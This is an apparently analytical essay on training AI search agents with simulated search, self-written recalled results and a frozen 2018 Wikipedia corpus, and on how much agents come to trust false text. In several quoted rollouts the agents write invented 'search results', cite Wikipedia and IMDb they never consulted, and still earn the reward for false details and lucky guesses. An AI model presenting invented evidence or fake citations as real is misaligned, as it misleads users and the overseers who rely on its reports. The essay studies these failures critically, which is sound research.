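In ZeroSearch's second published rollout, the question is who is married to the actor who played the sergeant major in *We Were Soldiers*. All five snippets about the actor, Sam Elliott, correctly name Katharine Ross, so the agent is right to believe them. An agent that trains with Google on questions like this also has little reason to doubt what it reads.

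The difference between the two environments may therefore be one of degree. Sun and colleagues attribute the less stable rewards of training on Google to the varying quality of real documents, which would mean that live results more often failed to provide the right answer. But a document can fail in this way by omitting the answer or by giving a wrong one, and they don't report how often documents from either source gave a wrong answer. Without those figures, the closed-loop argument is a reason to expect agents trained with ZeroSearch to be trusting, but it does not establish that they are more trusting than agents trained on Google.

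### How accurate are simulators?

The Qwen Team's AgentWorldBench, released in June 2026, compares simulated environments with real ones. It contains 2,170 cases in which an agent took an action and the team recorded what the real environment returned. A simulator predicts the response, and a language model grades the prediction against the record from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The team converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100.

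Search was the hardest of the seven domains. The best score was 37.82, from the larger of the team's own simulators, with GPT-5.4 just behind at 37.26. In the next hardest domain, operating web pages, the best score was 54.66, and in software engineering it was 68.49. The team attributes the low search scores to the web's constantly changing content and the difficulty of keeping facts consistent over a long series of searches.

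Factuality was also the weakest of the five qualities, and it remained so throughout the training of the team's smaller simulator. Its grade rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, the largest relative improvement of any quality. Format improved quickly and leveled off after about 90 of the 440 steps. Three judge models gave different absolute grades, but all ranked factuality last.

These grades measure how closely a simulator matches a recorded response, which differs from how often it is wrong. An accurate simulated page can lose points for differing from the record. False details can also escape a penalty. Under the instructions for judging search, the judge should penalize facts missing from the record only when the record clearly contradicts them, so the invented president could pass if the real results never mentioned who ran the Tour de France.

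An average can also hide the error that matters most. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models describes predictions that closely resemble the real response but omit the one detail that determines the agent's next action, such as the product it was looking for. Similarly, a search result with one wrong date is useless to someone who needs that date, even if nearly every word is right.

This benchmark did not include ZeroSearch's simulators, which have an easier task because they only need to write something that fits the query and the answer. Still, the scores suggest that ZeroSearch's invented details are not due only to its models being small and old, since much larger simulators also have trouble getting facts right.

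Better simulators may also make false details harder for an agent to spot. The Qwen Team follows one simulated search for the film *Big Eyes* through training and presents the resulting web addresses as increasingly realistic, but a realistic address can still lead nowhere.

### Do agents come to believe the inventions?

The Qwen Team warns that simulating a real search engine can introduce made-up but plausible facts that the agent later treats as true. This is one of its reasons for training search agents in fictional worlds, where an invented fact can't replace a real one. The team compares how well agents complete search tasks, but doesn't test whether any agent picked up a false belief from a simulator.

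The other experiments leave the same gap. Kabra and colleagues mention the risk of hallucination as a reason to generate their environments from rules, but they measure search performance, not that risk. Rousseau and colleagues show false documents to 12 systems, including Search-R1, but not to a ZeroSearch agent. These studies therefore neither confirm nor refute the reasonable prediction that planted falsehoods are dangerous.

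In research on "model collapse", each model in a series trains on text from the previous one. Over the generations, rare facts tend to disappear and errors accumulate. These findings don't settle what happens in ZeroSearch, which differs in three important ways. Its agent doesn't train on the simulator's words, its reward comes from an outside answer key, and its simulator stays fixed, so the agent's mistakes never feed back into the search results.

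The two cases would become more alike if developers trained new simulators on the output of agents that had learned from old ones. The Qwen Team suggests that future work could have agents and simulators improve by challenging each other, which would be a step in this direction. Whether errors would build up depends on how often developers compared the simulator with real search results.

A developer could test without much difficulty whether an agent had absorbed falsehoods from simulated search results. The developer could save every snippet from a training run, pick out the false statements, and ask the agent about them before and after training, with its search tool switched off for the questions. Comparing its answers with those of a second agent, trained on the same questions with Google, would show how much of any change came from the simulator. To test whether the simulator also changed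 how the agent treats what it reads, the developer could give both agents the same pages with a few wrong answers inserted and count how often each agent repeated them.

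## What does an agent learn by searching its own memory?

In self-search, the agent writes its own search results from memory, so it doesn't need the second model that ZeroSearch uses. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning) and then connected them to real search engines.

### Query and results from the same model

The prompt tells the model to reason first, write a query if it lacks some knowledge, and then write the search results itself, with a different pair of markers around each part. The model can repeat these steps before it answers. It writes the whole rollout in one pass because no program interrupts it to insert documents, as one does in Search-R1. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote the query "first Nobel Prize in Physics", three numbered results naming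 Wilhelm Röntgen, and then his name as the answer.

Training with an outside search engine aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R))

where x is the question, y the rollout, r its reward and R the retrieved text. The first term is the average reward of the policy model π. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, in which KL measures the drift and β, here 0.001, sets the weight of the penalty. In self-search the policy model also writes the retrieved text, so R becomes part of y and drops out:

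E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The answer key, which enters through r, is now the only information from outside the model. The reward depends mostly on the answer, with a weight of 0.1 on format:

| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |

A program checks the rollout's format but not whether the results are true. It tests whether the rollout starts with reasoning and ends with an answer, whether results follow every query, and whether any part is empty.

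When the model writes the search results itself, a new question is whether to mask them from the training loss. Fan and colleagues trained two Llama models with and without masking. With masking, the models scored higher, searched more and reasoned in more detail. They suggest that masking keeps the model from copying the retrieved text. The benefit may not be general, since three of four models did better without masking in a variant of the training that replaces the answer key with the model's own most common answer.

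Masking also doesn't keep the recalled text fixed, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the results. Fan and colleagues tested what happens if the text does stay fixed, by having a frozen copy of the starting model write the results. Training collapsed after about 100 steps. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 21.9, against 35.2 in normal self-search, and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 22.4, against 43.1. The agent and its "search engine" apparently have to change together. The scores don't show whether the passages become more accurate as they change or just become better at naming the answer that the model was going to give anyway.

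### How much is in memory?

Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of a model's k attempts is correct. With 1,024 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 87.2% on Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, compared with about 35% for a single attempt. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it reached 81.2%, close to the 81.4% of a Llama model nearly nine times its size.

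Some of the success at pass@1,024 is luck, because a model that guesses the right answer once in 200 attempts has a better than 99% chance of guessing it at least once in 1,024. A high pass@1,024 is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows when the question asks for a year or for yes or no.

In practice, someone with a question has no answer key to pick out the one correct attempt. They could instead take the most common answer, but the accuracy of this majority voting improved only slightly as the number of attempts grew. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model may keep repeating the same wrong answers. The model often has the right answer in its memory but cannot reliably pick it out.

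In two published attempts, a model searching its own memory was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In one, the search results it wrote described Derrickson as a Canadian who grew up in Ontario. In the other, they correctly described him as American. Both answers followed from the results the model had written, including the false ones.

Reinforcement learning makes a single attempt much more reliable. After training, the instruction-tuned 3B Llama model averaged 35.2 on six question sets without any real search, while the best ZeroSearch and Search-R1 agents of that size scored 34.0 and 32.6 with Google. For the 8B model, the scores were 43.1, 41.5 and 40.4. With Qwen2.5, however, the 3B self-search agent scored 26.0 to ZeroSearch's 33.3, and the 7B agent scored 30.2 to 37.7. These results contradict Fan and colleagues' conclusion that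 self-search consistently beats training with an external search engine. The method works best for models that already know a lot, and Llama models seem to store more of the facts in these tests than Qwen models.

The training needs no search service or simulator, and it was 5.5 times faster than ZeroSearch in a comparison on the 8B Llama model.

### Why would it help to read one's own notes?

A model that writes a search result from memory draws on what it already knew. Other research helps explain why this can still improve its answers.

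In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied simple questions that need only one fact. They first replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on one question set to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of its content. They then showed the model the facts it had recalled in its real reasoning, leaving out any that gave away the answer. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. In one case, a list of earlier kings of Nepal helped the model recall the tenth. A search result that the model writes itself could help in both ways, by adding computation and by supplying related facts.

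An agent can recover only some facts by searching its own memory. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, and only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored.

Reinforcement learning seems to improve a model's access to facts it has already stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall better. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on obscure facts it had probably never seen, then asked it for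 unrelated, common facts it had previously failed to produce. It got 10.1% of them right, compared with 0.96% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same obscure facts, which suggests that few of the new successes were luck. Most of the gain depended on generating new rollouts as the model changed, since the model got only 2.4% right when trained on a fixed set of its own correct rollouts.

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Chen and Chen asked what a model gains from its own predictions. Their agents played a text game about household tasks, such as finding a CD and looking at it under a lamp. Before each move, the model predicted the outcome of every available action, then rated the actions. When Chen and Chen supplied the true outcomes instead, three models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often. The models' own predictions changed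 their accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The predictions did help over whole games, however. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 90.3% of its games with them and 81.3% without, even though about two thirds of the objects it expected to find and went looking for were not there. With a note that only repeated what the agent had already seen, it completed 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that a self-written prediction mostly restates the agent's beliefs when it has to choose, so the agent does not have to search through a long history.

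If the same holds for search, self-written results can help an agent recall what it knows but can't correct its mistakes. Text from another model sometimes can correct them, as in the game, where predictions from the larger Qwen model raised the accuracy of an 8B Llama model by 5 points. The Llama model's own predictions described 86% of impossible actions as successful. An agent that writes its own search results may similarly tend to find whatever it looks for, though a household game is only indirect evidence of this.

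### Does self-search reduce hallucination?

Fan and colleagues say SSRL shows that internal knowledge has the potential to reduce hallucination. Their evidence is that agents give more correct answers after training. If an agent always answers, more correct answers mean fewer invented ones. But Fan and colleagues did not measure whether the passages leading to the answers were true.

They publish five rollouts in which trained agents answer from memory. All five answers match the key, yet three of the rollouts contain false statements in the self-written results:

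| Question | Self-written result | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Is Aryeh Ben-Eliezer older than Jason Pociask? | Their birth years are 1937 and 1971 | Their birth years are 1913 and 1983 |
| Are *Dictyosperma* and *Huernia* both genera? | *Dictyosperma* belongs to the asparagus family | It is a palm |
| When did Philadelphia last win the Super Bowl? | The Eagles had not won since 1980, but won in 2017 | They had never won before the 2017 season |

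Like the invented details in ZeroSearch's snippets, these errors cost the agent no reward. In the first rollout, the agent ran a second "search", wrote the same false date for Ben-Eliezer, and described it as confirmation. The Super Bowl answer matches the key but was already out of date when the paper appeared, because the Eagles won again in February 2025. (Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate.)

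An answer-based reward should discourage some false recall, because false facts tend to lead to wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini's reasoning, 41.4% of rollouts with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On an easier question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions explain part of the gap, since they produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between rollouts for the same question. These results support Fan and colleagues' claim, but only for errors that affect the answer.

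The reward also gives an agent no reason to admit ignorance. In the correct format, "I don't know" scores 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, and a guess might be right. This matters most when an agent's memory is poor. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the trained agents answered between 2.7% and 7.0% correctly from memory.

Developers can check recalled passages if they have the original text. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to store about 170,000 news documents in its weights and to write out a relevant passage before answering. Their reward compares the passage word for word with the original document. They avoided comparing meanings because the model might have learned to write passages that were similar but wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 35.1% of questions about the news correctly with this reward, compared with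 32.2% when the reward covered only format and the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still sometimes distorts what it has memorized. SSRL's passages would be harder to check this way because they draw on everything the model read in its original training, so there is no single document to compare them with.

### Replacing recalled results with real ones

Fan and colleagues next took the trained agents and replaced their self-written results with real ones, from Google or a local corpus. They removed formatting that the agents had not seen in training, but did not train them any further. The table shows average scores on the six question sets:

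| Model | Memory only | One real search | Up to three | All searches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four agents improved with real search, and Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 18 points. They were clearly able to use real search results, even though they had seen none in this training. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did best without any real search.

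Fan and colleagues suggest that this model has trouble using outside information, perhaps because such information differs from what the model writes for itself. The model also had the best memory of the four, so real search results may have added less and displaced more answers it already remembered correctly. With one real search, it lost 8.6 points on Natural Questions and 6.8 on TriviaQA, where its memory had done well, but gained 4.6 and 2.6 points on two multi-hop sets where its memory was weaker.

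The SimpleQA test helps separate these explanations because none of the models could rely on memory there. Real search raised Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0% to 35.0%, while the other three models reached between 45.5% and 51.0%. Llama-3.1-8B can therefore use real results, but less well than even the smaller Llama model, so both explanations are probably partly right.

The fall to 35.5 may exaggerate the problem. This agent averaged only 2.6 searches when all of them were real, so limiting it to three searches should have made little difference, yet it scored 40.2 without the limit. Two of the six scores behind the 35.5 also don't fit the number of questions implied by the agent's other results. A loss of about three points is a safer estimate.

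The order of the results matters too. Three of the four models improved when Fan and colleagues replaced only the first result with a real one, but none improved when they replaced only the last. An early mistake from memory may send later queries in the wrong direction, so that accurate results come too late to help. Or the agent may have already settled on its answer and give its own earlier text more weight than the real evidence. The second explanation would be more worrying, but we can't tell from average scores which is correct.

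Real search also lowered scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find on the web. Fan and colleagues had trained these agents on the test questions themselves, with the variant that uses the model's own most common answer in place of the answer key. A 3B Qwen model scored 3.9% from memory and 1.4% with real search, and a 3B Llama model scored 6.2% and 4.1%. The researchers think the training made the agents rely too much on memory. The agents usually ran a single query, and they tended to pick a candidate answer and check it against the question instead of working toward an answer step by step.

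One of the paper's examples suggests that lucky guesses also played a part. The question describes a footballer without naming him and asks how many league goals he scored for a former club. Working from memory, the agent wrote that Daniel Sturridge had moved from Manchester City to Liverpool after scoring 76 league goals for City. Sturridge actually joined Liverpool from Chelsea and scored far fewer than 76 goals for City, but the correct answer happens to be 76, so the agent got credit. With real search, the agent queried "Professional football player transferred in 2010s", got general articles about transfers, and answered 105. That query was too vague to find the right player, but the agent hadn't known the answer from memory either. The scores are low enough that a few such guesses make a noticeable difference.

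### Searching only when unsure

Since memory is sometimes good enough, Fan and colleagues also tried using real search only when the model seemed unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The first search is always real, and later ones are real only if entropy rises as the agent writes its query. Otherwise, the agent writes the search results from memory.

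This reduced the average number of searches by 20 to 42%, depending on the model. The count includes self-written searches, so the number of real searches may have fallen by more. For three models, the average score stayed within 1.5 points of the score with only real searches. Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained the most from real search, lost 3.4 points.

This approach can fail because entropy measures a model's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is false. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong birth date, its entropy may not rise, and it will write that date into its own search results without checking it.

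### Memory and evidence between the same markers

Fan and colleagues can switch an agent to real search without retraining because real results go between the same markers that held recalled text in training. But because the markers are the same, the agent has no indication of where a claim came from. With entropy-guided search, a single rollout can contain a passage from a web page followed by one the agent made up, in the same format.

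The recalled text can even name sources. For a question about who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, one agent wrote three results that credit Barbara Windsor, two "according to Wikipedia" and one "according to IMDb". It had not consulted either site. To verify the claim, it ran another self-search and wrote three more results citing the same two sites. Windsor is the right answer, but the six results repeat a single memory, and the repetition adds no evidence. A user who read this rollout would see what looked like agreement between two independent websites.

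Self-search could also affect how much an agent trusts real pages. During training, the text between these markers always expresses the model's own beliefs, so the agent has little reason to treat it as coming from an outside source that might be wrong. It may then trust real search results too readily. Or, having learned to rely on its memory, it might ignore real pages that contradict it. Fan and colleagues' tests don't settle this, because they measure accuracy with ordinary search results and don't plant false ones.

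One remedy is to label the two kinds of text. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sends each query both to a search engine and to the model's own memory, and presents the two results separately. The model generates the memory result from the query alone, so its earlier reasoning can't influence that result. The agent then states which source it used, and earns an extra reward if its answer is consistent with that source.

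Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how often an agent's reasoning had no basis in the information provided, which they call evidence fabrication. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 16.1% under Search-R1, 6.8% with separate sources, and 4.1% when the extra reward was added. Most of the improvement came from separating the sources. Some of it may be due to how the test counts memory, since a remembered fact that would look unsupported in the agent's reasoning could count as supported once it appears as a labeled source. The agent also became more accurate, averaging 41.4% compared with 37.2% under Search-R1.

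Neither the labels nor the extra reward tests whether a source is right. An agent that remembers something false, correctly labels it as a memory, and repeats it in its answer still earns the reward for consistency.

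## What does a frozen copy of Wikipedia teach about trusting text?

In self-search, nothing outside the model corrects a false memory before the agent answers. A frozen corpus at least contains text that people wrote and edited. Search-R1 made a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia the standard corpus for training search agents.

### The Search-R1 setup

The corpus is older than search agents. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) prepared it in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* for programs that look up passages once and extract an answer. They removed tables, lists, disambiguation pages and the summary boxes beside articles, then cut the remaining prose into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Each passage starts with its article's title.

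To search it, Jin and colleagues use E5, a model that turns any text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is the dot product of their vectors:

score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

The score is high when the two texts have similar meanings, whether or not the passage is true. The agent receives the three passages with the highest scores.

The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the reward is exact match. Each rollout allows four actions, including the answer. Jin and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it can search as often as it wants. They deliberately left out any advice to check or reflect on what it finds, to see what training would produce without it.

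Search-R1's 2025 scores are now mostly of historical interest. Its 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and 27.6% for the same model trained to reason without searching. Researchers have since changed most of the training setup. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer Qwen3-8B model, has it call the search tool in its native format, trains only on multi-hop questions, and repairs the corpus. Zhang and colleagues replace Wikipedia with their invented world, then finish with 200 training steps on Wikipedia to adapt the agent to real articles. Their 7B agent averaged 58.6%, against 52.6% for the best Search-R1 model of that size, with a language model judging the answers.

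Search-R1 remains a strong baseline. Zhao and colleagues compared its plain outcome reward with three methods that also assign credit to individual steps. The plain reward had the highest average in three of five settings.

### What the snapshot leaves out

The snapshot lacks most of the cues that readers on the web use to decide whom to believe. The table is inferred from how Karpukhin and colleagues built the corpus, not from a count of its passages.

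| On the web | In the 2018 snapshot |
|---|---|
| Rival accounts of the same event | Usually one main article per subject, in which editors have already settled or summarized the dispute |
| Claims copied from site to site | Some repetition between articles, with no trace of which came first |
| Advertising | Some promotional prose, but no advertiser |
| Satire | Articles about satire |
| Outdated pages beside current ones | One cutoff date for everything, which the passages don't show |
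| Anonymous authors beside named ones | No author's name on any passage |
| Signs of who is speaking, such as a web address or a publisher | The article's title |

One of Jin and colleagues' rollouts contains an example for the advertising row. A passage about *Curious*, a Britney Spears perfume, lists "golden Anjou pear" and "vanilla-infused musk" among its scents and mentions its sales and an industry award. A reader would recognize this as marketing on a shop's website, but in the corpus it has the same format as any other passage.

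### Why source and repetition teach nothing here

Every passage in the snapshot comes from Wikipedia, so an agent can't use the source to tell good passages from bad ones. Titles vary, but they indicate a passage's subject, not its reliability.

An agent trained on a frozen copy of Wikipedia could learn to believe encyclopedia articles, or to believe whatever the search tool returns. Both habits earn the same reward in training, because the tool returns only encyclopedia articles. The agent's behavior would differ only when it reads something else, such as a blog post. It won't necessarily believe the post, but the training gives no reason to expect it to be more skeptical.

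Wikipedia contains some rival accounts, but repetition across its articles is a limited guide to whether a statement is true. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, based on manual checks of contradictions that a language-model system found. This isn't an error rate, because a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, and a mistake that several articles repeat may never produce one.

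Suppose, as a rough guess, that 3% of the relevant passages are false. An agent that believes the first one it reads is right 97% of the time. Perfect checking would add only three correct answers per hundred questions, and each check uses one of the agent's four actions.

The odds that a single passage is right are about 32 to 1. If the only alternative is one particular false answer, a second, independent passage that agrees raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1, while a copy leaves them at 32 to 1. An agent that mistakes copies for independent evidence will be far too confident, but it will give the same answer and get the same reward as an agent that recognizes them. It would lose reward only if copies of a false claim outnumbered passages stating the true one, which should be rare in an encyclopedia with one main article per subject.

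The answer key makes checking even less worthwhile. Karpukhin and colleagues explain that annotators marked the Natural Questions answers in Wikipedia articles. Where Wikipedia was wrong, the key may well contain the same mistake, and an agent that gave the correct answer would then lose the reward.

Jin and colleagues report that their agent sometimes verifies its conclusions. Their example is a question about where the singer behind the perfume *Curious* was born. The agent reads that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, then searches for McComb and finds an article about the city. I would call this search unnecessary rather than verification, because it confirms only that McComb is in Mississippi, which the agent had already read, and not that Spears was born there.

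### Many questions don't require reading

Language models normally learn from Wikipedia during their initial training. Zhang and colleagues object to the 2018 snapshot partly because it largely overlaps with that training data. Without further training or any search, their Qwen3-8B model correctly answered 32.6% of the questions in seven test sets. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 35.7% after training without a search tool and 47.9% after training with one.

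When a passage and the agent's memory give the same answer to a question, the agent gets the same reward whether it reads the passage or ignores it. Training on such questions therefore doesn't teach the agent which to believe when they disagree.

Zhao and colleagues found a more serious version of the problem. HotpotQA and two similar multi-hop sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, list the documents that support each answer, but 295,331 of these documents were missing from the snapshot. Of the researchers' 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had no supporting evidence that the agent could retrieve.

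Those questions affect training only when the agent gets them right in some rollouts and wrong in others, since equal rewards leave the model unchanged. The agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including 831 that it got right in every rollout. The other 866, almost 10% of the training set, had a mixture of right and wrong answers. For these, training strengthened whatever the successful rollouts had done, which Zhao and colleagues think was mostly guessing from memory. Some successes may have come from other passages that contained the answer, since the datasets don't list every possible source.

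They then added the missing documents and retrained the agents. The table shows average exact match on five question sets, with every agent tested on the repaired corpus:

| Training method | Trained on the original corpus | Trained on the repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1: final answer only | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO: also compares steps taken in similar situations | 44.1 | 47.2 |
| IGPO: also rewards steps that make the correct answer more probable | 43.7 | 49.1 |
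| Tree-GRPO: compares branches that split off from the same rollout | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Repairing the corpus improved the Search-R1 agent by 5.8 points. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of corpus changed scores by at most about one point, so the missing evidence explains the gap.

This experiment shows that training on an incomplete corpus can reward an agent for answering without evidence, which is bad for faithfulness even if every passage in the corpus is true. The added documents are ordinary Wikipedia text, so the experiment tests the effect of coverage and doesn't measure what happens when documents are false.

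### What agents learn from good and bad search engines

A developer can also keep the corpus fixed and change how well the agent can search it. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four search engines. One returned random passages, and another used BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method. The other two used E5, one with a fast approximate search that misses some good matches and the other with a slower exact search.

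Each agent in this table used the same engine in training and testing. Recall measures how much of the needed information the engine finds.

| Search engine | Average recall | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0 | 24.1% |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% |

The agent that received random passages soon stopped searching. It scored 24.1%, a little below the 27.6% of the earlier model that had no search tool. The BM25 agent searched more often as training went on, while the E5 agents settled on a moderate number of searches.

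Searching more did not necessarily mean reading more carefully. One question asks which member of the Hells Angels stabbed a concertgoer in 1969. The BM25 agent identified the concert as Altamont and searched twice more, but both times got a passage about fossil insects named after members of the Rolling Stones. It then wrote that its search had identified "Ronnie Biggs" and gave the answer "Charlie ISHAM". Neither name appears in the printed excerpts. (The correct answer is Alan Passaro.)

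On another question, the BM25 agent did better than its score suggests. Asked which American animator's style the film *Delicatessen* follows, it said it lacked the information and answered "Fail to answer". The agent trained on random passages guessed Tim Burton, and neither received a reward. The exact E5 agent was rewarded for answering Terry Gilliam, which matches the key. That answer stretched its evidence, since the printed part mentions only that the film's North American release was "presented by Terry Gilliam".

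To see whether these lessons depended on the engine, Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested three of the agents on engines they had not trained with, including Google. The test used 512 questions from Bamboogle, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Combining the three sets gives these shares of correct answers:

| Engine in training | Tested on BM25 | Tested on E5, approximate | Tested on E5, exact | Tested on Google |
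|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% | 44.1% |
| E5, approximate | 27.3% | 27.1% | 30.7% | 48.0% |
| E5, exact | 28.9% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 47.3% |

The search engine used in testing matters much more than the one used in training. Every agent gained at least 11 points when it moved from exact E5 to Google, whereas differences of two or three points between agents could easily be due to chance with 512 questions. The BM25 agent trained on poor results but still made good use of better ones, so there is no sign that it learned a lasting distrust of search.

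These agents learned how useful their search tool was on average and adjusted how often they used it. Judging individual documents is a different skill, which requires accepting one passage and rejecting another from the same set of results. An agent with excellent judgment would also stop using an engine that returned only random passages, so the experiment can't reveal whether any of the agents had this skill. Giving the random-passage agent access to Google would have been an interesting test. If it still didn't search, it would have learned to avoid the tool without learning how to judge text.

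The effect of an incomplete corpus on how often agents search also varies between agents. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the Search-R1 agent averaged 2.2 searches after training on the incomplete corpus and 1.7 after training on the repaired one, which fits the BM25 result. The IGPO agent showed the opposite pattern, averaging 1.7 searches after training on the incomplete corpus and 3.0 after training on the repaired one.

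In a related test from the original Search-R1 experiments, the agent received one, three or five passages per search, and its average scores were 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively. Jin and colleagues suggest that the fourth and fifth passages were often irrelevant or misleading, which may have discouraged the agent from using what it retrieved. This would again be a lesson about search results in general. A simpler explanation may be that the agent never saw the last two passages. Their settings limit retrieved text to 500 tokens, and a passage is about 200 tokens long according to the later study, so the last two would not have fit unless they raised the limit for this test.

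### The case for a clean corpus

There is still a good argument for training on Wikipedia, because an agent that has to learn to write queries, combine facts and detect lies all at once may learn none of them well. A clean corpus lets a developer teach searching first, repeat an experiment exactly, and trace a failure to its cause. Zhao and colleagues could find the missing documents only because the corpus was fixed and public.

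I find the argument about repeatability convincing, but repeatable experiments on the same flawed corpus can still mislead. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested all four methods on the original snapshot, the averages were within about one point of each other and Search-R1 came third. On the repaired corpus, the averages were almost five points apart and Search-R1 came first.

Higher scores after training don't show that an agent writes better queries, which weakens the claim that a clean corpus isolates search skill. Zhao and colleagues took the search histories of their trained agents and, at each step, had the untrained model write the next query instead. For three of the four training methods, the untrained model's queries found more of the supporting documents. For Search-R1, they found 41.7%, compared with 37.2% for the trained agent's queries. The trained agent was better at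 avoiding documents it had already seen.

Researchers can at least count errors in a frozen setup. Karpukhin and colleagues tried to match each question in the Natural Questions training set to its answer passage in the snapshot, and could keep only 58,880 of the 79,168 questions. They attribute the failures to differences in Wikipedia versions and text processing, so a failed match doesn't prove that the answer is missing from the snapshot.

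Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model check the questions that Search-R1 trains on. It flagged 20.64% of them:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 12.75% |
| The question is unclear | 4.71% |
| The listed answer is wrong | 2.82% |
| The question mixes languages | 0.36% |

One of the wrong answers gives the name of the monkey in *The Lion King* as "Kwaheri" instead of Rafiki.

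The largest category probably does less harm to training than its size suggests. One question asks for the rank of India's economy, and the answer key gives "seventh" where the auditing model gives "fourth". An agent searching a 2018 corpus may well find the older figure, which would match the key even though both are out of date. Zhang and colleagues reply that the question gives no year, so the agent has to guess which figure the key contains. That objection is fair, but it applies only when the corpus contains several figures.

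One of the audit's own corrections also depends on the date. The answer key wrongly lists Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister, as India's second-longest-serving chief minister. The audit corrects this to Naveen Patnaik, but he reached second place only in 2023, so no passage from 2018 could support that answer.

Because the corpus is fixed, a developer could add false documents and know exactly which ones are false. Researchers have since tested Search-R1 agents this way, but the standard training setup contains no planted falsehoods.

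## Does practice in a closed environment carry over to the live web?

The agents that Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained on the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot answered more questions correctly with Google than with the snapshot. ZeroSearch's agents also did well on Google, and most of the SSRL agents improved when real search results replaced the ones they had generated themselves. Agents trained in a closed environment can therefore use the live web. Finding out what this training leaves out is harder, because it requires training a second copy of the same model on the live web and testing both copies there. Training a second copy is expensive, and most of the experiments below don't include one.

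### Two copies of the same model

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, made this comparison with an agent that answers questions about pictures, for example by identifying an uncommon landmark. The agent can search for similar images or for text. They trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 6,549 questions, which a language model had written from news stories. In training, one copy ran its text searches on a 2025 download of Wikipedia, and the other used Google. Both then took five tests with Google.

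After one pass through the questions, the copy trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.8% and the copy trained on Google scored 1.9 points higher, so closed training kept over 96% of the accuracy. Tool calls were also 13 times faster with the local system, taking 457 seconds compared with 6,018 for the live one. Yan and colleagues present this as the speed-up in training, but it covers only the time spent on tools, so the speed-up for a whole run would be smaller.

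The accuracy gap could be due to chance. One of the five tests, MMSearch, has only 171 questions but counts for a fifth of the average, and 16 more correct answers there would have closed the gap. But one pass is only about 51 updates to the model, and a live-trained copy might increase its lead in a longer run. Yan and colleagues trained their final agent for two passes, both on Wikipedia, and it averaged about 53%, but it has no live-trained counterpart for comparison.

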